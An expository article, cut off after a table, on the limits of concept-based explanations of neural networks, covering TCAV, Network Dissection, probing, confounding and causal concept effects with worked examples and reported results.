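# The limits of concept-based explanations: correlation, biased concept sets and missing concepts

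## How concept-based explanations are made and what they claim

A concept-based explanation describes what a trained neural network does in terms of concepts, which are properties that a person can recognise or name, such as "striped", "red" or "has a bed in it". A neural network is a long calculation whose settings a training procedure has adjusted using examples. It might take in a grid of pixel values and produce a score for each possible answer. The numbers it computes in between have no names, so they need to be translated into terms a person can understand. Older explanation methods describe the network's behaviour in terms of its input. A saliency map, for instance, marks the pixels to which the output is most sensitive, but the viewer must work out what those pixels have in common.

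*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives a typical example. A scene classifier, a network that sorts photographs by kind of place, labels a photograph "bedroom". The explanation is a list of 37 concepts with weights, starting with bed (+4.2), coffee table (−1.5), sky (+1.3), sofa (−1.3) and television (−0.9), and ending with flower (−0.1). To apply it, one adds up the weights of the concepts present in the photograph. A photograph with a bed, a windowpane (+0.8), a cushion (+0.4) and a sofa scores 4.1, which favours "bedroom", while one with a sofa, a coffee table and a television scores −3.7. Most of the weights are unsurprising, but the +1.3 for sky is odd. The list alone doesn't show whether the classifier responds to sky or whether sky just tends to appear in photographs that it labels "bedroom" for other reasons.

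People want such explanations partly because they are global, meaning that they cover a whole class of outputs at once. A saliency map covers a single picture, so anyone who wants to know how a classifier treats cats in general has to look through many maps and generalise by eye. People also want explanations in their own terms. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, designed their method so that someone with little knowledge of machine learning could test a finished model for any concept, such as gender, whether or not the model's builders had thought of it. In some of their experiments, about 30 pictures from a search engine were enough to define a concept.

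There is some evidence that concept-based explanations help people understand models. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) describes an experiment with pictures of objects such as cabs and cucumbers, each with a caption printed at the bottom. Some models had learned to rely on the object and others on the caption, and 50 people had to tell which was which. With saliency maps, 52% got it right, about the same as guessing. With concept scores, nearly everyone did. The task was easy, though, because the answer had to be one of two concepts and both were provided. In a harder test by Ramaswamy and colleagues, people had to predict which of four scene classes a model would choose. They were right 64.8% of the time with an eight-concept explanation and 60.0% with only ten example pictures per class, a small difference given how widely individuals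 varied.

### Activations, layers and probe datasets

A network computes in layers, each of which takes the numbers from the layer before and produces new ones. The numbers a layer computes for one input are its activations. If the layer has 512 units (or "neurons"), the activations for one photograph are a list of 512 numbers, which can be pictured as a point in 512-dimensional space. Splitting the network in two at a chosen layer is often convenient. *FastCAV* (2025), a paper on computing concept directions faster, writes this split as $f(x) = h(g(x))$, where $g$ turns the input $x$ into activations and $h$ turns the activations into the output.

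The activations alone don't show which of them, if any, relate to beds. Making that link requires inputs already labelled with concepts. The probe dataset is the labelled data on which one runs the trained model for this purpose, and it usually differs from the model's training data. The concept library, or concept set, consists of all the concepts available to an explanation, together with the examples or labels that define them.

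The most widely used probe dataset for images is Broden, which Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) assembled from several existing collections in *Network Dissection*. Its labels include 584 kinds of object, 234 kinds of object part, 47 textures and 11 colours, most of them marked pixel by pixel. A pixel on the leg of a black cat has the labels "cat", "leg" and "black".

Definitions of "concept" vary across the field. The survey *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2025) starts from a broad definition that includes colours, objects and even ideas. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept more precisely, as a function that assigns every input a number from 0 (absent) to 1 (present). Under this second definition, a concept is a property of the input,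 and the network may or may not have anything inside it that corresponds to the concept. The procedures below address that question in different ways.

### Labelling single neurons

Network Dissection, a method by Bau and colleagues, uses four steps to name individual neurons in image networks. In the networks they studied, a neuron produces a small map for each picture, with high values where it responds strongly.

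1. Run every picture in Broden through the network and record the neuron's map each time.
2. Find the threshold that only 0.5% of the neuron's values exceed, counting every position in every picture.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of its labels and keep the region above the threshold.
4. Compare these regions with the regions that carry each concept's label.

The comparison is a ratio called intersection over union. Write $M_u(x)$ for the region that neuron $u$ picks out in picture $x$, and $L_c(x)$ for the region labelled with concept $c$. Then

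$$\mathrm{IoU}_{u,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_u(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_u(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

The value is 1 if the two sets of regions coincide and 0 if they don't overlap. Bau and colleagues count a neuron as a detector for a concept if the value is above 0.04, and if several concepts pass, they keep the one with the highest value. This threshold is lenient. Two regions of equal size reach it when they share about 8% of their area, so "this is a lamp neuron" can be a much weaker claim than it sounds. They report that using other thresholds changes the number of detectors found but not how networks rank against each other.

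As a check, raters looked at the image patches to which each neuron responded most and judged whether the automatic label fitted. Among neurons that people could interpret, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels in the last convolutional layer of a scene classifier, compared with 91% of labels written by humans. In the first layer, they accepted 37% of the automatic labels and 82% of the human ones.

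In a second experiment, Bau and colleagues replaced the 256 neurons of that last layer with random mixtures of them, by rotating the activation space. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Yet the rotation loses no information, and a network that undoes it in the next step gives exactly the same outputs. Two networks can therefore behave identically on every picture while one has detectors for five times as many concepts as the other.

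### Concept activation vectors and the TCAV score

Kim and colleagues look for a concept as a direction in the whole activation space, which need not match a single neuron. The user collects examples of the concept, such as photographs of striped things, and counterexamples, usually random photographs. The network turns both sets into activations at a chosen layer, and a linear classifier learns the flat boundary that best separates them. The concept activation vector (CAV) is the direction at right angles to that boundary, pointing toward the concept examples. If the classifier separates the two sets poorly, researchers usually infer, as in the *FastCAV* paper, that the network has not sufficiently learned the concept at that layer.

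So far the class "zebra" has played no part. It comes in with the next step, which measures how the zebra score reacts when the activations move a little way along the CAV. Let $v_C$ be the CAV for concept $C$, scaled to length 1, and let $h_k$ be the score that the rest of the network computes for class $k$. The sensitivity for one input is a directional derivative:

$$S_{C,k}(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h_k(g(x) + \epsilon v_C) - h_k(g(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla h_k(g(x)) \cdot v_C$$

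The gradient $\nabla h_k$ lists how fast the class score rises with each activation, and the dot product adds up those rates, weighted by the CAV's components. With two neurons, for example, a gradient of (2, −1) and a CAV of (0.6, 0.8) give 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4. This is positive, so a small step in the "striped" direction raises the zebra score for that picture. For another picture with a gradient of (1, −1), the same CAV gives −0.2, so the step lowers the score.

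TCAV, short for testing with concept activation vectors, turns these numbers into one figure for the class by counting. If $X_k$ is the set of inputs with label $k$, then

$$\mathrm{TCAV}_{C,k} = \frac{|\{x \in X_k : S_{C,k}(x) > 0\}|}{|X_k|}$$

A score of 0.8 for stripes and zebras means that the small step raises the zebra score for 80% of zebra pictures. Only the sign of the derivative counts, so a concept that raises the zebra score slightly in every picture gets a higher score (1) than one that raises it a lot in half of them (0.5).

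Any two sets of images yield a CAV, even two random ones, so Kim and colleagues add a significance test. They refit the CAV many times, typically 500, against new random counterexamples, and keep the concept only if the resulting scores differ significantly from 0.5. The method linked red with fire engines, stripes with zebras and Siberian huskies with dogsleds in two widely used image networks. For similar concepts, such as brown and black hair, the user can fit a relative CAV with examples of one concept as the counterexamples for the other.

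### A linear model from concept labels to the output

The bedroom list comes from a simpler procedure, which Ramaswamy and colleagues use as a baseline. They ran a classifier with 365 scene classes on a probe dataset and recorded its output for each picture. Then they fitted a logistic regression, a standard statistical model that adds up weighted inputs, to predict that output from the picture's concept labels alone, coded as ones and zeros (bed 1, sofa 0, sky 1). A penalty on the size of the weights pushes many of them to zero, which leaves a short list of concepts.

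This calculation does not use the activations, so two classifiers that give the same outputs on the probe dataset receive the same explanation, even if they compute those outputs differently.

A related method, interpretable basis decomposition, does go inside. In many networks the final class score is a weighted sum of the last layer's activations, so each class $k$ has a weight vector $w_k$ of its own. As Yeh and colleagues describe it, the method first fits concept vectors $c_1, \dots, c_m$ in much the same way as CAVs, and then approximates the class's weights by a combination of a few of them:

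$$w_k \approx a_1 c_1 + a_2 c_2 + \dots + a_m c_m$$

The numbers $a_1, \dots, a_m$, which cannot be negative, become the weights in the explanation. The output looks much like the bedroom list, but it describes the classifier's parameters, whereas the logistic regression describes the classifier's behaviour on one collection of pictures.

### Building concepts in, and finding them without labels

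All of these procedures explain an existing network, whereas a concept bottleneck model is designed to use concepts in its calculation. One part predicts named concepts from the input, such as beak shape and wing colour in a bird photograph, and a second part predicts the species using only those concept scores. Each training picture needs labels for both its concepts and its species, and the commonly used bird dataset covers 112 concepts. A user can look at the scores behind a prediction, or overwrite a wrong one and see what the model then predicts. According to *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026), later versions relaxed the need for fully annotated data, first by building the bottleneck from CAVs, which need only some representative examples per concept, and then by having a language model write the list of concepts.

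Whereas TCAV and Network Dissection start with a list of named concepts, other methods extract candidate concepts from the activations and name them afterwards. Kůr and colleagues work through one of these, ICE. The user supplies pictures of one class and chooses how many concepts to look for. ICE collects the activations at every position in every picture and searches for that many directions whose non-negative combinations best reproduce them. A person then looks at the pictures in which each direction is strongest and names the direction if they can. To explain a prediction, ICE multiplies the average amount of each direction in the picture by that direction's weight in the class score. Sparse autoencoders take the same approach on a larger scale, rebuilding activations from a few active directions out of a very large learned dictionary.

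### Readable, correlated, used

The evidence for a statement like "the bedroom classifier relies on beds" may support any of three claims. The concept may be readable, meaning that someone can recover it from the activations. It may be correlated with the output, so that the classifier outputs "bedroom" more often when a bed is present. Or the model may use the concept, meaning that the output would change if the concept changed and everything else stayed the same. An explanation is faithful when it describes what the model uses, whether or not people find it plausible.

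A concept can be readable from a network's activations even if the network doesn't use it. For example, telling tenses apart doesn't help a network trained only on past-tense sentences do its task, yet its activations reveal the tense of a new sentence. A concept can also correlate with a network's output without affecting it. If a classifier responds only to beds, most of the pictures it labels "bedroom" will also contain a bedside lamp, but removing the lamp wouldn't change the label.

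The tense example comes from an experiment by Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*. They trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained some of the networks only on pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, about 70,000 of them, so that tense could not help with the task. They then trained a probe, a small separate classifier, to identify the tense of new sentences from the networks' activations. For one type of network, the probe was right 82.8% of the time, compared with 82.9% for a network trained on an equally large sample of ordinary pairs. Guessing gives 50%. Much of the tense information seems to have come from the ready-made word representations with which the networks started. When they started networks with random representations instead, the probe's accuracy fell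 from 82.5% to 61.4%.

This result shows only that training gave the network no reason to use tense. To show that the network ignores tense, one would also have to change the tense of a sentence and check whether the output changes. The result still weakens the inference from "readable" to "used", because the probe's accuracy was practically the same whether or not tense could have helped the network.

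A model cannot act on what its activations do not contain. According to *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022), a property must therefore be extractable for a model to use it, but being extractable does not mean it is used. A linear probe may also fail even when the concept is there, because no flat boundary can separate it. A probe that succeeds may only be good at learning whatever labels it gets. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) cites a probe that reached 97.5% on a real linguistic task and 91.9% on a control task where each word was assigned a random label.

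Researchers in this field have long conflated different claims. The review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) collects examples. Researchers have taken a successful probe as a sign that information is readable, that it is extractable, or that the representation is good in general. Some have held that a linear probe in particular identifies features the original model uses.

A concept can correlate with a classifier's output without the classifier using it, mostly because of confounding. Two things are confounded when they occur together because of a common source, so that one seems to have the effect of the other. For example, beds and bedside lamps appear in the same photographs because people put both in bedrooms. If we sort photographs by whether they contain a lamp, the group with lamps will also contain most of the beds. The classifier will label far more of that group "bedroom", so the lamp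 will look important even if the classifier relies only on the bed. Collecting more photographs of the same kind does not help, because beds and lamps will still appear together.

An intervention breaks the link by setting a concept to a chosen value, instead of looking for cases where it happens to have that value. For example, one can remove the lamp from a photograph of a bedroom, leave the bed and everything else unchanged, and run the classifier again. If the output changes, the lamp is the reason. *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (2019) defines the causal concept effect as the average of such changes over many inputs.

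Most of these procedures don't show that the model uses a concept. A neuron's label in Network Dissection, or a CAV that separates its examples well, is evidence that the concept can be read from the network's activations. The weights in the bedroom list are correlations between labels and outputs, and Ramaswamy and colleagues themselves suspect that such methods "sometimes learn correlations rather than causations". Poeta and colleagues say the main drawback of explaining a finished model through concepts is that the model isn't guaranteed to use them. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the wider field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude that concept-based methods typically establish correlational claims, but can support causal ones when researchers combine them with interventions, such as removing the parts of the network associated with a concept. Bottleneck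 models are a partial exception because their output depends on the concept scores by construction, although a score can carry information beyond the concept's meaning, which researchers call leakage.

The TCAV score is harder to classify. It uses a derivative, which correctly measures how the network's later layers respond to an infinitesimal change in the activations. But the change is along a direction chosen because it separates one set of images from another. Whether a step in that direction is equivalent to adding only stripes depends on how else the two sets differ.

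## Why a concept can score high when the model does not use it

To judge whether a concept's score is too high, we need to know how much the concept affects the output. Goyal, Feder and colleagues define that effect in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, using a simple model of how pictures are produced. Something in the world determines which concepts $C_0, \dots, C_k$ are present, and some combinations, such as bicycles with cars, are more common than others. A generating process $g$ then turns the concepts, plus chance details such as the lighting, into a picture $I$. The classifier $f$ receives only the picture.

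An intervention changes the first stage. The expression $do(C_0 = 1)$ means that someone sets $C_0$ to "present", whatever value it would have had, leaves the other concepts alone and lets $g$ produce the picture. The causal concept effect (CaCE) is the average difference this makes:

$$\mathrm{CaCE}(C_0, f) = \mathbb{E}_g[f(I) \mid do(C_0 = 1)] - \mathbb{E}_g[f(I) \mid do(C_0 = 0)]$$

Without the intervention, one gets the plain conditional difference, which Goyal and colleagues call ConExp:

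$$\mathrm{ConExp}(C_0, f) = \mathbb{E}[f(I) \mid C_0 = 1] - \mathbb{E}[f(I) \mid C_0 = 0]$$

ConExp compares pictures that happen to contain the concept with pictures that don't. If a classifier responds to beds and ignores bedside lamps, the lamp's CaCE is zero, but its ConExp is large because most pictures with bedside lamps also contain beds.

The value of CaCE depends on the process that generates the data. Pasting a car into a photograph is a different intervention from photographing a street with a car parked in it, and a classifier may react differently to the two. The definition also assumes that one concept can change while the others stay fixed, which is impossible when concepts exclude each other, as "night" and "daylight" do.

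### The coloured bars

The true CaCE is unknown for most photographs, and estimating it requires separate methods, so Goyal and colleagues made pictures they could edit perfectly. Each picture shows a red or green bar that is either horizontal or vertical, and a small network learns to classify its orientation. Changing only the bar's colour gives an exact counterfactual pair, so the average change in the network's output over the test pictures is the true CaCE of colour. Goyal and colleagues then varied how often bars of each orientation were red.

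| Red among horizontal bars | Red among vertical bars | True CaCE | ConExp | ConExp of a colour-blind network | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 98% | 2% | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 99% | 50% | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.96 |

The column for a colour-blind network is calculated only from the percentages, with equal numbers of horizontal and vertical bars. In the first row, 60% of red bars and 40% of green bars are horizontal, so a network that uses only orientation and is always right has a ConExp of 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20. The measured value was 0.21, although recolouring the bars made no difference to the output. In the second row, the network depended on colour and ConExp was 1.00, but a colour-blind network would have reached 0.98. In this experiment, ConExp mostly measures how the colours and orientations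 are mixed in the test pictures.

TCAV scores are on a different scale from CaCE. They measure how often a step along the CAV raises the class score, not by how much, and a concept with no influence should score near 0.5. So a TCAV score of 0.76 next to a CaCE of 0.00 doesn't mean that TCAV overstated the effect by 0.76. The score is still misleading, because a value well above 0.5 suggests that redness favours "horizontal", and recolouring the bars shows that it doesn't.

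The TCAV scores don't rank the networks reliably either. Goyal and colleagues also trained a network on data in which 90% of the horizontal bars and 10% of the vertical bars were red. Given enough training data, the network still did not use colour. Its CaCE was zero, but its TCAV score was 1.0, the same as that of the network with a CaCE of 0.58.

A high score can still be correct despite correlation, though. At 98% and 2%, the network relied quite heavily on colour. A strong enough correlation in the training data can lead a network to use a concept that has nothing to do with the task, and the TCAV score alone does not show whether this has happened.

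### The mechanism by hand

Two activations are enough to reproduce the error. The first, $a_1$, encodes orientation (+1 for horizontal, −1 for vertical), and the second, $a_2$, encodes colour (+1 for red, −1 for green). The output is $h(a_1, a_2) = a_1$, so colour has no effect and its CaCE is zero. As before, 90% of horizontal bars and 10% of vertical bars are red.

The simplest way to get a CAV is to subtract the mean activations of the counterexamples from those of the concept examples. Of every 100 red bars, 90 are horizontal and 10 vertical, so their mean orientation is (90 − 10)/100 = 0.8, and their mean colour is 1. For green bars, both values are the same with a minus sign. The difference is

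$$(0.8,\ 1) - (-0.8,\ -1) = (1.6,\ 2)$$

The gradient of the output is (1, 0) everywhere, so the derivative along this direction is 1.6, or about 0.62 after scaling the CAV to length 1. The derivative is positive for every bar, so the TCAV score is 1.

The derivative is correct, since a step along (1.6, 2) does raise the output. But this step makes a bar both redder and more horizontal, and only the change in orientation affects the output, so it is a mistake to call the step one towards red.

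A much weaker correlation gives the same score. With 60% and 40% the difference of means is (0.4, 2), which barely leans towards "horizontal", but the derivative is still positive for every bar. Because TCAV discards the size of the derivative, a slight tilt in the CAV counts as much as a large one. (In a real network the gradient varies from picture to picture, which may be why Goyal and colleagues measured 0.76 here and not 1.)

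A regression on concept labels, like the one behind the bedroom list, can avoid this error only if the library contains the right concepts. Colour gets a weight of 0.8 when it is the only label used to predict the output, but zero when orientation is also included. The weight of +1.3 for "sky" could therefore reflect something that often accompanies sky in the photographs but has no label.

### Noise and the choice of classifier

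Kim and colleagues take the CAV from a linear classifier, and some linear classifiers would correctly show that the model in the example above does not use colour. A maximum-margin classifier places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples on each side. Red bars can only be at (1, 1) or (−1, 1), and green bars at (1, −1) or (−1, −1). The boundary is therefore the line where colour is zero, so the CAV is (0, 1) and the derivative is exactly 0. The number of bars at each point doesn't affect this result, as long as there is at least one.

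Real activations vary for many reasons besides the concept. Suppose that each activation also contains independent random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The colour activation is now sometimes misleading, and orientation becomes useful evidence about colour, since a horizontal bar is probably red. A linear classifier fitted by least squares to a large sample points in the direction

$$\left(\frac{1.6}{0.36 + \sigma^2},\ \frac{2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

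where 0.36 is the variance of orientation among bars of one colour. Dividing the first component by the second gives $0.8\sigma^2/(0.36 + \sigma^2)$. This is 0.02 for a standard deviation of 0.1, 0.33 for 0.5 and 0.59 for 1. It is always positive, so the TCAV score is 1 in all three cases. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the colour activation alone identifies practically every bar, and the small remaining tilt is still enough.

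Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that maximum-margin classifiers can also use activations that the concept does not cause. They assume conditions that favour the classifier, namely that each activation either is caused by the concept or serves the model's main task, and that the concept's activations alone separate the examples perfectly. The classifier will still give weight to the main-task activations if these can separate the margin points, which are the examples that would lie closest to the boundary if the classifier used only the concept's activations. When the concept has a single activation, as colour does here, the classifier gives weight to the main-task activations only if they can separate those points.

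The noise-free bars do not meet the condition, because horizontal and vertical bars of both colours lie on the margin. With noise, only a few bars lie closest to the boundary. Because 90% of red bars are horizontal and 90% of green bars are vertical, those few are likely to be red horizontal bars on one side and green vertical bars on the other. Orientation then separates these bars, and the classifier uses it.

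Some researchers prefer the difference of means for other reasons. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) point out that a classifier adjusts its direction to cancel noise, which can turn it away from the concept even when the two are unrelated. They tested this on three sets of images in which they controlled the concept: skin lesions with added timestamps, hand X-rays with increased brightness, and computer-generated birds with exchangeable parts. They found the true direction of the concept by comparing each image with its edited version. The difference of means was closer to this direction than the classifier's was in all 13 convolutional layers of one network, although the classifier separated the examples better. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025), a paper on separating correlated concepts, uses difference-of-means CAVs throughout.

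However, averaging removes only variation that is unrelated to the concept. Orientation is related to colour in the bars, so it remains in the difference of means. Balanced examples would solve this problem. If half the red bars and half the green bars are horizontal, the difference of means is (0, 2). But to balance the examples, one must already suspect that orientation is a problem and have labels for it.

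### What the significance test rules out

TCAV's significance test, which uses about 500 sets of random counterexamples, removes some false results. In one layer of a widely used image network, a CAV for "dotted" scored high for zebras, but it failed the test. Among the CAVs that passed, "striped" was consistently the most important concept for zebras.

This test does not detect confounding, because the confounding is in the concept examples, which stay the same in every run. For example, suppose the concept examples are 50 red bars, 45 of them horizontal, and each run compares them with 50 bars picked at random. In the two-activation network, the difference of means favours "horizontal" unless at least 45 of the random bars are horizontal too, which happens about twice in a billion draws. All 500 runs will give a score of 1, so the result will be highly significant. Replacing the concept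 examples with random pictures, to see what score a meaningless concept gets, wouldn't help either, because random bars are not mostly horizontal and the red ones would stand out from them.

A concept can also pass the significance test because of a chance pattern in its examples. Suppose that colour and orientation are unrelated, but 27 of the 50 red examples happen to be horizontal. The CAV then leans towards "horizontal" in about 66% of the runs. Over 500 runs, an average of 0.66 differs significantly from 0.5. The runs redraw only the counterexamples, so they cannot show how much the result depends on the choice of concept examples.

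Kim and colleagues also give direct evidence that TCAV can be right. They took the networks trained on captioned pictures of cabs and cucumbers and measured each one's accuracy on pictures without captions, which shows how much it relied on the captions. The TCAV scores closely tracked this measure.

Each caption example in the experiment kept the caption but had all its other pixels randomly shuffled, so a step towards "caption" could not also be a step towards "cab". The experiment therefore supports TCAV when the examples isolate the concept. A few dozen pictures of striped things from a search engine may not isolate stripes, because striped things may have many other features in common.

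### Concepts that are harder to learn than the class

Another reason to doubt an explanation is that its concepts may be harder for the network to recognise than the class they are meant to explain. If an explanation attributes "bathroom" to toilets and showers, it seems to imply that the network first detects these objects and then infers the bathroom. That would be surprising if toilets were harder for it to recognise than bathrooms.

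Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this by running labelled pictures through a trained image network and fitting a linear classifier for each concept to the activations. They scored the classifiers by normalised average precision, which measures how consistently a classifier ranks pictures with the concept above pictures without it, adjusted for how common the concept is. A perfect ranking scores 100%. The median score was 7.6% for the Broden concepts and 37.5% for the 365 scene classes that researchers use them to explain. In the bird dataset used with concept bottleneck models, the median was 2.3% for the concepts and 65.9% for the species.

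Ramaswamy and colleagues also looked at the five most important concepts that interpretable basis decomposition gave for each of ten randomly chosen scene classes. In every class, at least one of the five was harder to learn than the class itself. For kitchens and bathrooms, all five were. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, while its five concepts scored 39.9% (toilet), 18.8% (shower), 12.6% (countertop), 11.1% (bathtub) and 9.6% (screen door). They conclude that an explanation should use only concepts that are easy to learn, which is necessary but not sufficient for the explanation to be correct.

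A network can use concepts that are harder to recognise than the class itself, because it can combine several weak signals into a strong one. For example, if five concept detectors are each right 70% of the time and make independent errors, a network that predicts the class by majority vote among them is right 84% of the time.

The bird species scores come from a concept bottleneck model, whose output depends on its concept scores by construction. Either the model combines many weak concept predictions, or its concept scores carry information beyond the concepts' meaning. In both cases, the low figure for the concepts doesn't show that the model doesn't use its concept scores.

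The low figures may also result from too few labelled examples. Ramaswamy and colleagues included every concept with more than ten positive examples, and a classifier fitted to so few pictures may do badly even if the network detects the concept well. The comparison also favours the classes because their scores come from networks trained to recognise them, whereas each concept got only a linear classifier on top of a network trained for something else.

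That network had learned to label everyday objects, not scenes, so it may have been the wrong place to look for showers and countertops. To address this concern, Ramaswamy and colleagues repeated the test with a network trained on scenes and found no significant difference. This largely resolves the concern, but they tested only the layer just before the output. A network could detect a toilet in an earlier layer, use it as evidence for "bathroom", and no longer represent it clearly near the end. A linear probe can also miss information that is present, as *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out.

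*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) describes a network that uses information a probe can hardly read. Huang and Chang trained an image network to count black shapes, then used activation patching, which copies activations from one picture's run into another's. In the middle layers, they copied the activations at the position of one shape in a two-shape picture to the same shape in a one-shape picture. The network's answer changed from 1 to 2, even though the shape was present in both pictures. Those activations therefore helped to determine the count, although linear probes recovered the count from them only poorly. The network was small and the task artificial, but the result is enough to show that a network can use information that a probe reads poorly.

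Filtering concepts by learnability can also make an explanation less plausible. The art gallery class scored 27.4%, and the five concepts in its explanation included binder (42.6%), painting (10.5%) and sculpture (0.7%). Keeping only concepts that are easier to learn than the class would keep binder but remove painting and sculpture. Low learnability is a reason to check a concept by intervention, but only a weak reason to rule it out.

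### Information that is present but unused

In the counting network's final layers, by contrast, probes read the count from the same positions with more than 90% accuracy, but copying those activations between pictures no longer changed the answer.

Similar evidence comes from language models. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) studied BERT, an early language model trained to fill in missing words. They fitted a linear probe for a grammatical property, removed the directions it used from the activations, and repeated this until no linear probe could do better than always guessing the most common label. They then had the model predict words from the remaining activations. Removing any directions can do damage, so for comparison they removed the same number of random directions instead. The table gives percentages.

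| Property | Probe accuracy | Commonest label | Words correct before | After removing the property | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 94.0 | 94.3 | 93.9 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 86.1 | 94.0 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Part of speech (12 kinds) | 92.3 | 31.8 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Part of speech (45 kinds) | 89.5 | 13.2 | 94.1 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
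| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 94.1 | 7.1 | 12.3 |

Probes could detect phrase boundaries well, but removing the boundary information did not harm word prediction, whereas removing part-of-speech information harmed it a great deal. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the harm caused by removal, though six is a small sample. The last row is weak evidence, because removing the same number of random directions did nearly as much harm.

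The finding about phrase boundaries also depends on the task. In these runs, BERT could see the word it was predicting. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in BERT's training, removing phrase starts lowered accuracy from 57.7% by 0.8 points and removing phrase ends lowered it by 1.5 points, slightly more than removing random directions did. These runs also tested only the end of the network, and Elazar and colleagues suggest that an earlier stage may process phrase boundaries.

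Barez and colleagues note that amnesic probing assumes a procedure that can remove one property cleanly. Kumar and colleagues dispute this assumption because the method uses a probe to find the property, and the probe may have picked up correlated features. In the bar example, suppose someone takes (1.6, 2) as the colour direction and removes it from the activations. The output for a red horizontal bar drops from 1 to 0.12, and the output for a green one rises from 1 to 1.10. Removing "colour" therefore changes the output of a network that never used colour, and makes that output depend on colour.

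A drop in performance after a property is removed is therefore poor evidence that the model used the property. If the removal was complete and performance does not drop, that is better evidence that the model did not use it, at least in that layer and for that task. Elazar and colleagues removed only what linear probes could find, so some information about the property may have remained.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) deleted attention heads (the components that pass information between words) from GPT-2, a model that predicts the next word. It chose the heads that mattered most for reading a given property. Here too, a property's probe accuracy did not indicate how much the deletion harmed the model's predictions, although deleting whole heads may also remove unrelated information. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examined trials in which a language model had given a wrong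 answer. In one test condition, a linear probe on the final layer found the right answer in 73.9% of those trials, compared with about 2% by chance. The model may use the same information on the trials it gets right, so this is evidence only about those wrong answers.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (*Decodability is Not Causality*, 2026) examined a probe for truth in Google's open-weight language model Gemma-2-9B. They instructed the model to answer incorrectly when judging factual statements "True" or "False". They used a sparse autoencoder to break the model's activations into 16,384 features, then ranked the features twice, once by how closely they aligned with the probe's direction and once by how strongly small changes in them affected the answer. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

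Next they removed groups of features and counted how often the answer flipped. Removing 16 features that were high in both rankings flipped 13% of answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing features that were high only in the probe's ranking flipped about 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. Some of this gap follows from the design, since they had chosen the shared features partly for their influence on the answer. The gap was also narrower, at 12.2% compared with 8.5%, when they ranked the features on one half of the statements and tested them on the other. The features the probe weighted most heavily did affect the answers, but the size of their weights was a poor guide to how much.

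## Testing whether a concept changes the output

An intervention requires a second version of the input in which only the concept differs. That version is easy to produce for coloured bars, but nobody knows exactly what it would look like for a street photograph or a job application. Researchers therefore approximate it by generating one with another network, rewriting the text, or finding a real example that differs mainly in the concept. They can also leave the input alone and edit the model's activations.

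Statisticians would normally adjust for confounders. To measure the effect of a bedside lamp on a classifier's output, they would compare photographs with and without a lamp that match on everything else that matters, such as whether they show a bed. This requires a label for every confounder, and *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* objects that nobody can hope to account for all of them in natural images.

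### Generating the changed picture

Goyal and colleagues use a conditional variational autoencoder, a network whose encoder learns to compress a picture into a code (a list of numbers) and whose decoder learns to rebuild the picture from that code. Both parts also receive the picture's class label and concept label, so the code only needs to hold what the labels leave out, such as a bar's position and width. If the decoder gets the same code with the opposite concept label, the new picture should differ from the old one only in the concept.

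There are two ways to estimate the causal concept effect from this. One is to draw random codes $z_1, \dots, z_n$, decode each of them with the concept present and absent, and average the difference in the classifier's output:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[f(d(z_i, l_i, 1)) - f(d(z_i, l_i, 0))\right]$$

Here $d$ is the decoder, $l_i$ is a class label and $f$ is the classifier. The other way is to encode a real picture, decode it with the opposite concept label, and compare the classifier's outputs for the real and generated pictures. This also works for a single picture. In one example, a classifier had learned to tell women from men on data in which 95% of the women and 5% of the men wore glasses. Its score for "woman" fell from 0.88 to 0.40 when the autoencoder removed the glasses from a picture of a woman.

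To check the estimates against a known answer, Goyal and colleagues pasted a cut-out object into photographs of bathrooms and showers, always at the same size and in the same place, and trained a classifier to tell the two apart. They chose rooms that look alike because classifiers ignored the object when the rooms were easy to distinguish. Since they controlled the pasting, they could measure the object's true effect by leaving it out. ConExp is again the plain difference in the classifier's output between pictures with and without the concept.

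| Bathrooms with object | Showers with object | True effect | Estimate from random codes | Estimate from real pictures | ConExp | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.13 | 0.154 | 0.078 | 0.23 | 0.723 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.694 | 0.651 | 0.345 | 0.841 | 1.000 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.604 | 0.543 | 0.262 | 0.791 | 0.988 |
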